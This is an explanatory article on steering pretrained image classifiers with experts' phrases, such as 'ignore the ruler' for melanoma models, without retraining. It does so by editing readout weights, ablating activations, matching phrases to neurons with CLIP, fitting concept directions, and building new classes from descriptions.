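# Steering a pretrained network with experts' free-form explanations, without retraining it

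## What does steering without retraining mean?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through several layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values, called weights, and adds up the products to get the numbers for the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the right ones over many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A pretrained network has already been through this process. Steering it without retraining means changing its behavior without changing the weights used for most of its computation.

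The idea is appealing because experts can often explain a mistake in a few words. A dermatologist who sees a classifier label a harmless mole "malignant" may point out that the photograph contains a ruler, which should not affect the label. Correcting the network by collecting new photographs and retraining is slow, and further training can erase things it learnt before. If the network already computes a quantity that rises when a ruler is in the picture, a program could perhaps use the expert's phrase to find that quantity and switch it off.

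### The parts of the network

A network's representation is its set of activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) examines a melanoma classifier in which the last stage of the representation has 512 neurons, so each photograph of a skin lesion becomes 512 activations at that stage.

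The readout is the last set of weights, which turns the representation into an answer. For text classifiers, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) writes this step as p = softmax(Wf + b), where f is the representation (30 numbers for a restaurant review) and W and b are the readout. Softmax converts the scores Wf + b into probabilities p that sum to one.

A unit is one neuron or channel. A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as a single quantity. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, obtained directions by fitting a linear classifier to the activations of 70 images that show a concept and 70 that do not, and taking the classifier's coefficients. A unit or direction is a detector if its activation tracks something a person can name. Neuron 403 of the melanoma classifier, for example, appears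 to be a detector for measurement scale bars, because it is active when a photograph contains one.

Two auxiliary models, CLIP and the sparse autoencoder, come up often. CLIP places images and text in one space, so a program can measure how close the phrase "measurement scale bar" is to a picture. Dreyer and colleagues used a version trained on skin lesions to work out what the 512 neurons represented. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It is meant for units that serve several purposes at once. For example, Dreyer and colleagues studied an image classifier in which one unit helped to recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. A sparse autoencoder might split that unit's activity into a burrito feature and a dog feature.

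### Where an expert's words can act

If the model accepts text, the expert can type "ignore the ruler" into the prompt alongside the picture. This changes the input but not the weights. Prompting is the obvious alternative to more invasive methods, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't accept prompts.

A program can also change the network's activations during a prediction. It pauses the computation after some layer, overwrites the ruler unit's activation or subtracts the ruler direction, and then runs the remaining layers on the altered activations. The network processes the next photograph normally unless the program intervenes again.

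An edit to the readout lasts longer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues showed crowdworkers a word cloud for each unit, made from the phrases that activated it most, and asked which class the cloud suggested. The workers picked from fixed options, so they gave judgements about units rather than free-form explanations. The researchers then disabled the unhelpful units by multiplying W, entry by entry, with a mask that has zeros in those units' columns. Finally, they froze the part of the network that computes f, meaning they stopped updating its weights, and retrained the remaining readout weights on the original data.

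The last place to make a change is the weights that compute the representation, and only a change there retrains it. *FIND*, for example, involves some training but doesn't retrain the representation. The same review produces the same 30 numbers before and after, and only the way the readout combines them changes.

"Steering the representation" can mean two things. One is changing the representation's values on a single input, as when a program sets the ruler activation to zero for one photograph. The other is keeping the values and changing how the readout uses them for every later photograph. Neither changes the function the network learnt from pixels to activations.

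Other methods freeze the main network and train a separate component beside it. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) does this with a language model that draws small graphs of causes and effects to support its reasoning. A second model takes a faulty graph and a comment in plain English and produces a corrected graph. The average number of repeated nodes per graph fell from 2.11 to 1.25. However, a rule-based program wrote most of the comments, in imitation of human judges. The corrector was also a copy of T5-11B, the same 11-billion-parameter architecture as the main model, so freezing the main network does not imply that the method needed little compute. The corrector works only on finished outputs and does not change the main network's internal units.

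### Feedback that ends in training

Interactive machine learning, which studies how people can shape models through repeated feedback, has dealt with explanations for years. One of its early systems, EluciDebug, sorted emails with a simple probabilistic classifier and showed the user how much each word counted. A user who disagreed could raise or lower a word's weight directly. Steering by explanation was easy here because each weight belonged to a word, which isn't true of the weights in a deep network.

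Researchers mostly used feedback on deep networks to retrain them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, an overview by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), includes a table of 22 methods and how each uses feedback. Ten add a penalty to the training objective, for instance one that grows when the model relies on pixels the user has marked as irrelevant. Six turn the feedback into new or altered training data. The other six use different approaches, including *FIND* and a "band-aid" that stores the user's corrected rules and applies them on top of the model without retraining it. The band-aid worked as long as the rules stayed near the model's existing behaviour, but its results worsened when they moved far from it.

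Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, wrote that once someone finds an undesired property, "the only way to influence the model is to retrain it". Their own demonstration is close to steering, but it still retrains the network. An image classifier had mistaken a quagga, an extinct, brown-striped relative of the zebra, for a zebra. They fitted detectors for stripes, for the horse family and for black-and-white colouring inside the network, which let them write the correction as a logical rule: a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra. They then trained the network to satisfy the rule, and five rounds of training raised the degree to which it did so from 0.09 to 0.94.

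People still work this way. *Talking Back* (2025) lists confirming, rejecting and amending explanations as less common kinds of human input than labelled examples. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) fine-tunes two current language models on data reconstructed from people's reactions to generated websites. This feedback is on the websites rather than on explanations, but the result is again a new set of weights.

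### A ruler in the photograph

Take a toy classifier with three detectors and one score. It answers "malignant" when the score is above zero. One photograph gives these values:

| Detector | Activation | Readout weight | Contribution | After "ignore the ruler" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Colour variation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ruler | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
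| Bias (a constant) | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Score | | | 0.7 | −0.8 |

The score of 0.7 makes the answer "malignant", and the ruler contributes the most to that score. The expert writes "ignore the ruler", and a program sets the ruler's weight to 0 without changing the activations. The score drops to −0.8, so the answer becomes "benign".

The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made what they call a very rough count in a public collection of lesion images. They found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often want a size reference when they have diagnosed cancer. Their networks learnt to treat these measures as a sign of cancer. A network that Yan and colleagues trained on two later editions of the collection often relied on rulers to predict "benign" instead.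 The same three words from an expert would therefore lower one classifier's scores and raise the other's. As recently as 2026, *CAMEO* reported that heat maps of what drives a skin classifier's decision consistently highlight a ruler in the corner of the image.

Setting the ruler's activation to zero, rather than its weight, would have given the same result for this photograph and this score, because 1.5 × 0 and 0 × 1.0 are both 0. The two edits have different effects if the ruler unit feeds anything else. Suppose the network has a second output that uses the ruler to estimate the lesion's diameter, which dermatologists use as a sign of melanoma. Zeroing the one weight leaves the diameter estimate unchanged, while zeroing the activation removes the ruler's input to both outputs. If the unit sits in an earlier layer, zeroing its activation can also change the border and colour values computed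 in later layers.

A program can zero the activation for a single photograph, but a zeroed weight affects every photograph, which may be more than the expert intended. The weight can also become nonzero again if someone later retrains the readout, so *FIND* keeps its mask fixed during the final training.

A switched-off activation can also be set to its average instead of zero. If the ruler unit averages 0.5 over the training photographs, setting it to that average leaves a contribution of 0.75 and a score of −0.05, close to undecided. The average also keeps the edited classifier able to detect malignant lesions. If activations run from 0 to 1 and the ruler's weight is zero, the highest possible score is 1.0 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, so the classifier can never classify a lesion as malignant. This is because the bias of −2 was suited to a score that included the ruler's contribution, and nobody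 adjusted it. With the average in place, the highest possible score is 0.55, and the worst lesions are still classified as malignant.

### What the example takes for granted

The toy case depends on four assumptions: the network has the concept, the expert's phrase can be used to find it, the detector responds to what its label describes, and the edit has no other effect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, cannot yet show that these assumptions hold in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that the field must solve many open problems before many of its practical benefits arrive.

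Pretrained networks lack some of the concepts that experts use. Dreyer and colleagues searched a large image classifier for features of oxen and found units for horns and for water buffalo, but none for the Angus or Hereford breeds. If an expert explains a mistake by saying "that is a Hereford", this network has no unit for that concept to switch on or off. One can always train a new detector, but that requires collecting examples again.

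Even when the network represents a concept, a program still has to match the expert's phrase to it. "Ruler", "measurement scale bar" and "the thing on the left" may all refer to the same object, and the program may handle the first two well and the third not at all. Alternatively, people can name the units in advance. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), five annotators grouped and named image regions by hand. The difficulty then is that two people may choose different names.

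A unit's label can leave out part of what the unit detects. In the ox example, a unit that matched "long fur" depended on a grass detector in the layer below, so it seemed to encode long-furred animals on green grass. A unit labelled "ruler" may similarly respond to hair. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes an attempt to pick out rulers automatically by colour, which failed, probably because hairs have similar pixel values. A unit inside a network may not separate the two any better, so an expert who switches off "ruler" may also remove some of the network's response to hair.

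The fourth assumption looks like the weakest. Readout weights are fitted jointly, and Teso and colleagues note that they can be read as separate, additive importances only if the inputs are independent, which they seldom are. If doctors place rulers next to suspicious lesions, the weights on border and colour have already adapted to the ruler's presence. Yan and colleagues saw this problem in a data set where dark image corners were associated with melanoma. Directly editing the weights of a linear readout lowered accuracy from the untouched network's 60.9% to 57.2%, because the edit also hurt performance on the benign class. Training a new readout with a penalty for using dark corners raised accuracy to 83.2%. For rulers, the same training raised accuracy from 77.9% to 80.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between their runs.

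A test score can make a good edit look bad. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) point out in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* that removing a misleading cue usually lowers measured accuracy, because the model loses an advantage it would not have in the clinic. A better test is to add the cue to images that lack it and see whether the model's answers change.

Dreyer and colleagues ran that test on their melanoma classifier, the nearest real counterpart to the toy example. They labelled the neurons that stood for artefacts such as rulers, band-aids and red skin, and removed 40 of the 512 without any retraining. For comparison, they also retrained the network on photographs with such artefacts pasted in at random. Both versions did slightly better on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. When artefacts were inserted into the clean test images, the version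 with 40 neurons removed was still highly sensitive to them. A reddish tint alone cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity. The 472 neurons left after the removal plausibly still carried much of the same information, under other labels or none.

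## How are an expert's words matched to units inside a network?

When an expert writes "ignore the ruler", a person or a program has to find the part of the network that responds to rulers. People can look at what activates each unit and name the unit accordingly. A program can compare the expert's phrase with every unit and return the closest match, or it can compute a direction in the network's activation space from the phrase, without matching it to a unit.

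### Naming units by hand

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues tried the manual approach on 12 of the 200 bird species that a network recognises. The layer they wanted to explain had 4,096 features, too many to name one by one, so they added a small module for each species. Each module compresses the 4,096 features into five and reproduces the network's score for that species as a weighted sum of the five. Accuracy stayed the same for 11 species and rose slightly for the other. However, the annotators named features of the added modules, which are simplified copies, rather than the network's own units.

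For each photograph, the researchers kept the fewest features that together made up at least 90% of the positive part of the score, usually one to three. They drew a heat map for each feature to show which part of the photograph activated it. Five annotators then looked at all the maps for one species at a time, with maps from different features mixed together. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups as they liked ("throat", "open wing", "end of the white body"), and could leave maps out.

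In most species, the annotators left out roughly 20% to 40% of the maps. Some of those maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background, and others were clear enough but resembled too few other maps to form a group. The five annotators mostly agreed about which maps to name. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did. Most photographs had at least one named feature, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had names for all their important features.

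An expert who wants to switch off "wing" also needs to know whether "wing" corresponds to a single feature. The researchers measured this with two purity scores. Suppose an annotator puts ten maps in a group called "wing", and seven of them come from feature 1. The purity of that group is 0.7. Over all the named maps, the average from concept to feature was about 0.66. The second score goes the other way. If feature 1 produced 14 named maps, and its commonest name covers seven of them, its purity is 0.5. The average from feature to concept was about 0.52. (A plain average over the 12 species gives slightly higher figures, 0.71 and 0.57.)

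If the expert switched off the main feature behind a name, about a third of the maps with that name would come from features that were still on. About half of what the switched-off feature responded to would have had some other name. The correspondence is weaker than it looks, because there are only a handful of features per species and even random groups would score well above zero.

The researchers also compared the annotators two at a time by pairing groups that contained the same maps. When each group could have only one partner, the pairs accounted for 78% of the maps that both people had named. This rose to 91% when one person's group could correspond to several of the other's, as when "wing" covered both "open wing" and "body". Under one-to-one pairing, the names were equivalent ("beak" and "nose", for instance) for only 57% of the maps, but this rose to 98% if one name could cover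 part of the other. Two people usually identified the same thing but differed over how much of it the name should include. A few names, such as "multiple parts captured", would be of little use to anyone else.

The researchers used the names to summarise the network's predictions. With one annotator's names, the eye alone explained the predictions for over 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs. The researchers did not feed the names back into the network, and they left training on the named concepts to future work.

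### Searching the units for a phrase

Naming neurons by hand is slow, and the last feature layer of a common image classifier can have 2,048 of them. SemanticLens, a method by Dreyer and colleagues, uses CLIP to compare words with neurons automatically.

First, a program runs a collection of photographs through the network and keeps the ones that activate each neuron most strongly, usually 30 per neuron. It crops each photograph to the part responsible for the activation, so that a neuron for rulers is represented by pictures of rulers rather than of skin with a ruler in one corner. CLIP's image encoder turns each crop into a vector, called an embedding. The average of a neuron's 30 embeddings, written ϑₖ for neuron k, represents what the neuron detects. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that the crops don't share.

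CLIP's text encoder then turns the expert's phrase into a vector t in the same space. The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

People usually put the phrase into a template such as "a photo of a ruler", and the template adds something of its own to the embedding. The program therefore also embeds the template with nothing filled in, as a vector e, and subtracts its similarity. The search returns the neuron

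k* = argmaxₖ [cos(t, ϑₖ) − cos(e, ϑₖ)]

In an invented search with two-dimensional embeddings, the first number represents "ruler" and the second represents whatever all photographs have in common. The phrase "a photo of a ruler" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the empty template "a photo of" has (0, 1).

| Neuron | What excites it | Embedding | Similarity to phrase | Similarity to empty template | Difference |
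|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rulers | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| B | Skin, sometimes with a ruler | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C | Plain skin | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

For neuron A, the similarity to the phrase is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94. A search based on similarity alone would return neuron B, because B and the phrase both have a large generic "photograph" component, but after the subtraction the search returns A.

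Real margins are much smaller. In two of their analyses, Dreyer and colleagues discarded labels only if the difference fell below 0.025 or 0.01. Some cut-off is necessary because the formula returns the best-matching neuron even when none matches well. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes another way to remove what all phrases share, which is to average the embeddings of several captions for a concept and subtract the mean embedding of the captions in MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs.

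CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, labels a neuron by comparing its activations over many pictures with how well each candidate phrase matches those pictures. CLIP scores every picture against every phrase, which gives a table with one row per picture and one column per phrase. In the notation of *CEIR* (2023), which uses the same comparison to train a layer of named concepts, each entry is Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ), the dot product of the embeddings of picture i and phrase j. Suppose a neuron's activations on four pictures are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. If "ruler" scores high on the first two pictures and "hair" on the first and third, "ruler" is the better label. CLIP-Dissect chooses the label using a statistical measure of association that gives more weight to pictures that activate the neuron more strongly.

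Comparing activation patterns over whole pictures can confuse units for different things that appear together. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes have very similar activations on a collection of faces. Units for rulers and suspicious moles could be confused in the same way. Cropping the pictures is meant to prevent this.

In practice neither method clearly wins. Dreyer and colleagues scored labels by generating pictures of each candidate and checking how strongly they excited the neuron, with 1 for the most exciting candidate and 0 for the least. On the last layer of one classifier, SemanticLens scored 0.75 and CLIP-Dissect 0.71 when the candidates were the thousand ImageNet class names. With 1,344 finer labels for parts, colours and textures, SemanticLens scored 0.45 and CLIP-Dissect 0.49. Random labels scored below 0.1 in both cases, so the methods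 found something real, but a score near 0.5 leaves plenty of room for wrong labels. (A third system, MILAN, writes a new description for each unit instead of choosing from a list.)

### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues applied their search to the 512 neurons of their melanoma classifier, using terms dermatologists would recognise. They began with the ABCDE rule, a guide to the visual signs of melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), and wrote about 70 phrases for it, including "irregular pigment network", "ragged border", "blue-white veil", "larger than 6mm" and "crusty surface". A second list covered harmless moles and other skin conditions, with phrases such as "regular border" and "cherry angioma". A third covered things that should not affect a diagnosis, including "measurement scale bar", "ruler", "band-aid", "ink marker", "hairs", "red skin" and "dark corner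 visible".

The researchers took these phrases from clinical guidelines and earlier studies, not from dermatologists explaining particular mistakes. The audit therefore tested whether a program could find expert terms in a network, not whether it could handle whatever an expert writes. The audit also depended on the skin-lesion version of CLIP. In a field with no such model, a phrase as specialized as "blue-white veil" may have no useful embedding.

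The search found neurons for legitimate signs, including "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks" for melanoma and "regular border" for benign lesions. It also found neurons for scale bars (403), blue band-aids (508) and red skin (272). A label doesn't show whether a neuron affects the network's answer, so the researchers traced how much each one contributed to the two possible answers. Red skin and blue band-aids counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while scale bars counted slightly more towards "melanoma". The test set had no melanoma pictures with red skin or band-aids. If the same was true of the training set, both features were useful there for predicting that a lesion was harmless.

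The researchers used the labels to choose which 40 neurons to remove and to guide the retraining. They used the pictures that most strongly activated the labelled neurons to find training photographs with artefacts, which they dropped from the training set.

Removing the neurons left the classifier highly sensitive to inserted artefacts, perhaps partly because of how the researchers made them. They cut rulers and band-aids out of real test pictures and overlaid them on clean ones. For red skin, they blended 30% of a uniform pink into the whole image. This changes the colour of the lesion as well as the skin, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the tint's effect on neurons that detect legitimate colour signs. The retrained version was much less affected by the same tint, though, so a network can learn to tolerate it.

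This network was also relatively easy to search. The researchers had trained it with a sparsity penalty, which discourages many neurons from being active at once, and they found in other experiments that this makes neurons more specific. A network trained without the penalty would probably have more neurons with several uses and be harder to search.

An expert can only search for what they think of. Dreyer and colleagues studied how an ImageNet classifier recognises oxen, and inspected the neurons that matched none of their phrases. They found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tend to appear in the training pictures of oxen. They added these to the list of unwanted cues and tested the classifier on generated pictures without an ox. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the classifier's top five answers included "ox" more than half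 the time.

### Computing a direction from a phrase

A phrase may correspond to a combination of units rather than a single one. Such a combination can be represented as a direction fitted to pictures with and without the concept, as Yan and colleagues do. Interpretability researchers call this direction a concept activation vector. Fitting one requires new pictures for every concept, which removes much of the benefit of letting an expert type a phrase.

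Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, use CLIP's judgements in place of most of those pictures. They take about 1,000 ordinary photographs, half of which CLIP rates as close to the phrase and half as far from it. They then look for a vector v in the frozen network's space whose cosine similarity to each photograph's activations matches CLIP's similarity between that photograph and the phrase. With f(x) for the network's activations and s(x) for CLIP's similarity, training minimises the average of

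(cos(v, f(x)) − s(x))²

over the photographs. Only v changes.

Matching the raw numbers works badly, because similarities in the two models have different ranges. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale CLIP's values to the network's mean and spread. If CLIP's similarities average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a photograph at 0.26 is two standard deviations above average. If the network's similarities average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the target for that photograph becomes 0.70. (These numbers are invented.)

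The researchers tested the directions on 468 concepts, using each one to separate pictures that showed its concept from an equal number that didn't. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, ordinary concept vectors were right 68.9% of the time. The new method scored 67.2% without rescaling, 74.9% with it, and 77.5% with two further refinements. Training also used ten pictures with each concept and ten without, so these figures don't measure how well words alone work.

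Another of their tests used no labelled pictures. For each phrase, CLIP selected the 50 test photographs that fitted best, and the researchers counted how many were among the 100 that most activated the new direction. Depending on the network, 73% to 86% were, compared with about 5% for a random direction. This shows that the direction reproduces how CLIP matches phrases to photographs, so it will also reproduce any errors CLIP makes.

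Huang and colleagues also used the directions to correct classifiers. For 40 ImageNet classes they took descriptions from Wikipedia, such as "a cat animal with orange stripes" for the tiger cat, and computed a direction for each. They used the directions only to give more weight to the training photographs that activated them strongly, then retrained the final layer and kept the representation frozen. In one example, a tiger cat that had been misclassified as a tabby got a higher score for the right class.

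Accuracy rose by at most 0.91 percentage points on the 40 classes and 0.68 on all 1,000, where one network went from 75.60% to 76.28%. Knowledge distillation, a more general technique in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, raised the same network to 75.99%, over half of that improvement. The results show that text can guide a readout without doing harm, but they fall far short of showing that an expert's comment can fix a serious fault.

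An older method needs only one fit for all phrases. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) pass ImageNet photographs through a frozen network and CLIP, then fit a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's embeddings. The map computes Wᵀz + b, where z is the network's activation vector for a photograph, and W and b are chosen to minimize the squared error. A program can then compare any phrase with the network's representation of any photograph.

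The map also yields a direction in the network's own space. If t is the phrase's embedding, then

t · (Wᵀz + b) = (Wt) · z + t · b

The last term is the same for every photograph, so the phrase corresponds to the direction Wt, apart from the scaling in cosine similarity. A program could subtract that direction or reduce its weight in the readout.

Moayeri and colleagues mostly used their method to describe and classify images. The American lobster class had the highest average similarity to "red food", and within that class the uncooked lobsters scored lowest. On a dataset with labelled attributes, the similarities had an AUROC of 0.8, meaning that a random picture with an attribute scored higher than a random picture without it about 80% of the time. That is impressive for a network never trained on text, but it would be a poor basis for removing an attribute cleanly. Huang and colleagues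 compared Moayeri's method with others on ResNet-18 and found that it separated concepts correctly 70.0% of the time, slightly better than ordinary concept vectors and well below their own method.

If the network already accepts text, a program can get the direction without CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes giving a model a word such as "Jupiter", recording the model's activations at that word's position, and subtracting the average activations for 100 unrelated words. The difference is the direction for that concept. An ordinary skin classifier has no text input, so this method can't find a direction for the ruler.

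### A unit or a direction?

The advantage of a unit is that an expert can check it, for example by looking at whether the pictures that activate neuron 403 all contain scale bars. If no neuron matches the phrase closely enough, the search can report that the concept is missing.

A direction is harder to check because the methods above produce one for any phrase, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. Searching for "Hereford" in a network with no Hereford detector would still return a vector, probably one for brown cattle in general. Detecting this mismatch requires pictures of Herefords and of other cattle, which the expert hoped to avoid collecting.

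A concept rarely fits into one neuron. In one ImageNet classifier, SemanticLens labelled 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer "dog". To make the network ignore a dog in the background, an expert would have to switch off all 146, or choose a cut-off and hope that the rest didn't matter. One neuron can also respond to several things, and switching it off removes them all. A direction can include a bit of each relevant neuron and avoid both problems if the fit is good.

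Removing a direction also has side effects. For example, if two units have activations (1.0, 0.5) and the "ruler" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the amount of "ruler" in the activations is 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. Subtracting that much of the direction leaves (0.4, −0.3), which contains no "ruler". But many networks set negative activations to zero before passing them on, so later layers would receive −0.3 even though they never received negative values in training. This matters less at the readout, because removing the direction from the activations has the same effect on a linear score as removing it from the readout weights.

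Neither kind of match shows that the network relies on the concept. For directions, Huang and colleagues tested whether moving the activations along a concept's direction raises the score of a class with a closely related name. They measured the cosine between that direction and the direction that raises the score fastest, where 1 means the two are parallel. On ResNet-18, the cosine averaged about 0.25 for their method and about 0.06 for ordinary concept vectors. This is a clear improvement, but most of the concept's direction is still unrelated to the class score.

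The features of a sparse autoencoder are a compromise, because each is a direction in the original network, but a program can collect the pictures that activate it just as it would for a neuron. Dreyer and colleagues note that their search would work on such features, although they tested it on neurons.

### Vague, negated and relational tags

All of these methods match a concept to units in a network. An explanation such as "ignore the ruler" contains both a concept and an instruction, and only "ruler" should go into the search. Someone has to separate the two and decide how to carry out "ignore", for example by zeroing an activation or a weight.

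Synonyms are probably the easiest difficulty to handle. CLIP was trained on a huge range of captions, so similar phrases often have similar embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues used many near-synonyms in the melanoma audit, including "multicolored", "polychromatic" and "variegated color" for lesions, and "ruler", "measuring scale" and "size marker" for rulers. They pooled these lists and, in their account of the audit, don't compare the neurons each synonym would have found alone. That comparison would be useful because an expert usually supplies one phrase.

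Some experiments vary the words around the concept. Adding "photograph of a" before each label raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.54 for SemanticLens and from 0.58 to 0.59 for CLIP-Dissect. Huang and colleagues averaged many versions, such as "a bright photo of" and "a cropped photo of", and gained between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points on nine networks. Even words that add almost no meaning had a measurable effect, so the choice between "scale bar" and "the thing on the left" could have a large one.

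Vague tags are harder to match, because a tag like "irregular form" could fit dozens of neurons, and a ranked list doesn't show which of them fits the expert's meaning. Showing the expert the pictures that activate the top few neurons would let them choose, but it would take more of their time.

Other tags are precise but refer to something a photograph doesn't show. The audit's vocabulary includes "growing" and "changing", which describe a lesion over months. It also includes "larger than 6mm", but a close-up doesn't show absolute size unless something in the frame provides a scale. A search for that phrase might return the ruler neuron, since size is visible in pictures with rulers. The published results don't show whether this happened.

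Misreading a negation could do more damage, because it would reverse the expert's correction. "No ruler" and "ruler" share their most informative word, and if their embeddings are close, a search for "no ruler" will find the unit that detects rulers. For the full set of ImageNet classes, Huang and colleagues used phrases of the form "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ is the class that the network most often confuses with k. Accuracy rose, but the first half of the phrase already describes the right class, so the gain may have come from that half alone. Repeating the experiment without "not k′" would show whether it contributed anything.

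Keeping negation out of the embedded text is safer. Moayeri and colleagues retrieve pictures using several conditions, each with its own threshold on the similarity to one phrase. The same method could express "without a ruler" as a low similarity to "ruler", so CLIP would not have to process the word "without".

Relations such as "darker than the surrounding skin" suit this search least, because they compare two regions, while the search reduces the tag to one vector and each neuron to another. "The mole is darker than the skin" and "the skin is darker than the mole" contain the same words, so the search can separate them only if CLIP encodes word order. Cropping may also remove the skin needed for the comparison. Moayeri and colleagues had some success with "in a tree", but CLIP can recognise that setting as a whole, without judging which of two things is darker.

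If one detector tracks the darkness of the lesion and another tracks the darkness of the skin, a program could test whether the lesion is darker by subtracting the second value from the first and checking whether the result is positive. This requires two reliable detectors and someone to translate the expert's sentence into a subtraction. Another option is to train a model that maps a whole description to the importance of every neuron at once, which avoids translating the sentence by hand.

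## Can a written description build a new class from existing units?

A birdwatcher might describe a red-bellied woodpecker as a small, round bird with a white breast, a red crown and spotted wings. A network trained only on other species may already have units for red crowns and spotted wings. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) tried to build new classes from such units. Their method, Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT), uses the whole description to predict how important each unit in a layer should be to the new class, rather than matching each phrase to one unit. It then fits readout weights that give the units their predicted importance.

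Zero-shot learning is recognising classes without any training pictures of them. Classes with training pictures are called "seen" and the new ones "unseen".

### From a description to readout weights

The first step measures how much each unit matters to the seen classes. A unit matters to a class if a small change in its activation changes the class's score, and the gradient measures exactly this. In a convolutional layer, each unit has one activation for every position on an H × W grid over the picture, so the researchers average the gradient over the grid. The importance of unit n to class c is

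α_c(n) = (1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂o_c / ∂aᵢⱼ(n)

where o_c is the score for class c and aᵢⱼ(n) is the unit's activation at position (i, j). If the gradients at four positions are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the importance is 0.4.

These importances depend much more on the class than on the particular photograph, so a description of a whole class has some chance of predicting them. The researchers checked this on 10,000 animal photographs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the units in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.817 for two photographs of the same class and 0.076 for two of different classes.

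The second step learns to make that prediction. A description enters as a list of numbers k, for example one number for each attribute such as "yellow throat". The researchers fit a linear map M so that Mk points in the same direction as the importances, by minimising

1 − cos(Mk, α)

over the photographs of the seen classes. The cosine ignores the length of the two vectors, so the map only has to get the relative importances right.

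In the third step, the program applies M to the description of an unseen class and gets a list of target importances α_c. It adds a row of random weights w_c to the readout and computes the importances α̂_c that those weights produce. It then adjusts w_c to minimise

1 − cos(α̂_c, α_c) + λ‖w_c − w̄‖

where w̄ is the average of the seen classes' readout weights and λ sets the strength of the second term. The rest of the network stays frozen. Computing α̂_c requires some pictures, but they needn't show the new class. The researchers used random ImageNet photographs.

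In an invented example with three units, unit A responds to red patches, B to spots and C to water. The description has two numbers, one for "red crown" and one for "spotted wings".

| Class | Description | Importance of A | Importance of B | Importance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen class 1 | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Seen class 2 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New class | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

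If the map reproduces the first two rows exactly, its prediction for the third is their sum. Suppose the network turns the units into three later features, A, A + B and C, which the readout weights by w₁, w₂ and w₃. The importance of A is then w₁ + w₂, because A contributes to the first two features. The importance of B is w₂ and that of C is w₃.

Random starting weights of (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) produce importances of (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), whose cosine with the target is only 0.14. Weights of (0.2, 0.8, −0.1) produce the target exactly. With these weights, a photograph with activations A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0 scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4 for the new class.

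Doubling the new weights would leave the cosine at 1 but raise the score to 2.8, which might beat the correct answer if that were a seen class with a score of 2.0. The second term in the formula limits this by keeping the new weights close to the average of the old ones. In the animal tests, the best value of λ raised accuracy on the unseen classes from 33.9% without this term to 41.3%, but lowered accuracy on the seen classes by about three percentage points. With λ too large, the network learnt almost nothing about the new classes.

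The same fitting procedure could in principle encode the instruction "ignore the ruler" by setting the ruler unit's target importance to zero for an existing class, but Selvaraju and colleagues used it only to add classes.

### The test on seen and unseen classes

The researchers used two standard collections. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes for each species, and the other has 37,322 photographs of 50 animals, with 85 attributes each. The usual split treats 50 of the bird species and 10 of the animals as unseen. None of these classes appears in ImageNet, on which the networks were first trained. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) reports that 6 of the 10 test animals in an older split were ImageNet classes, and that every method did better on those classes.

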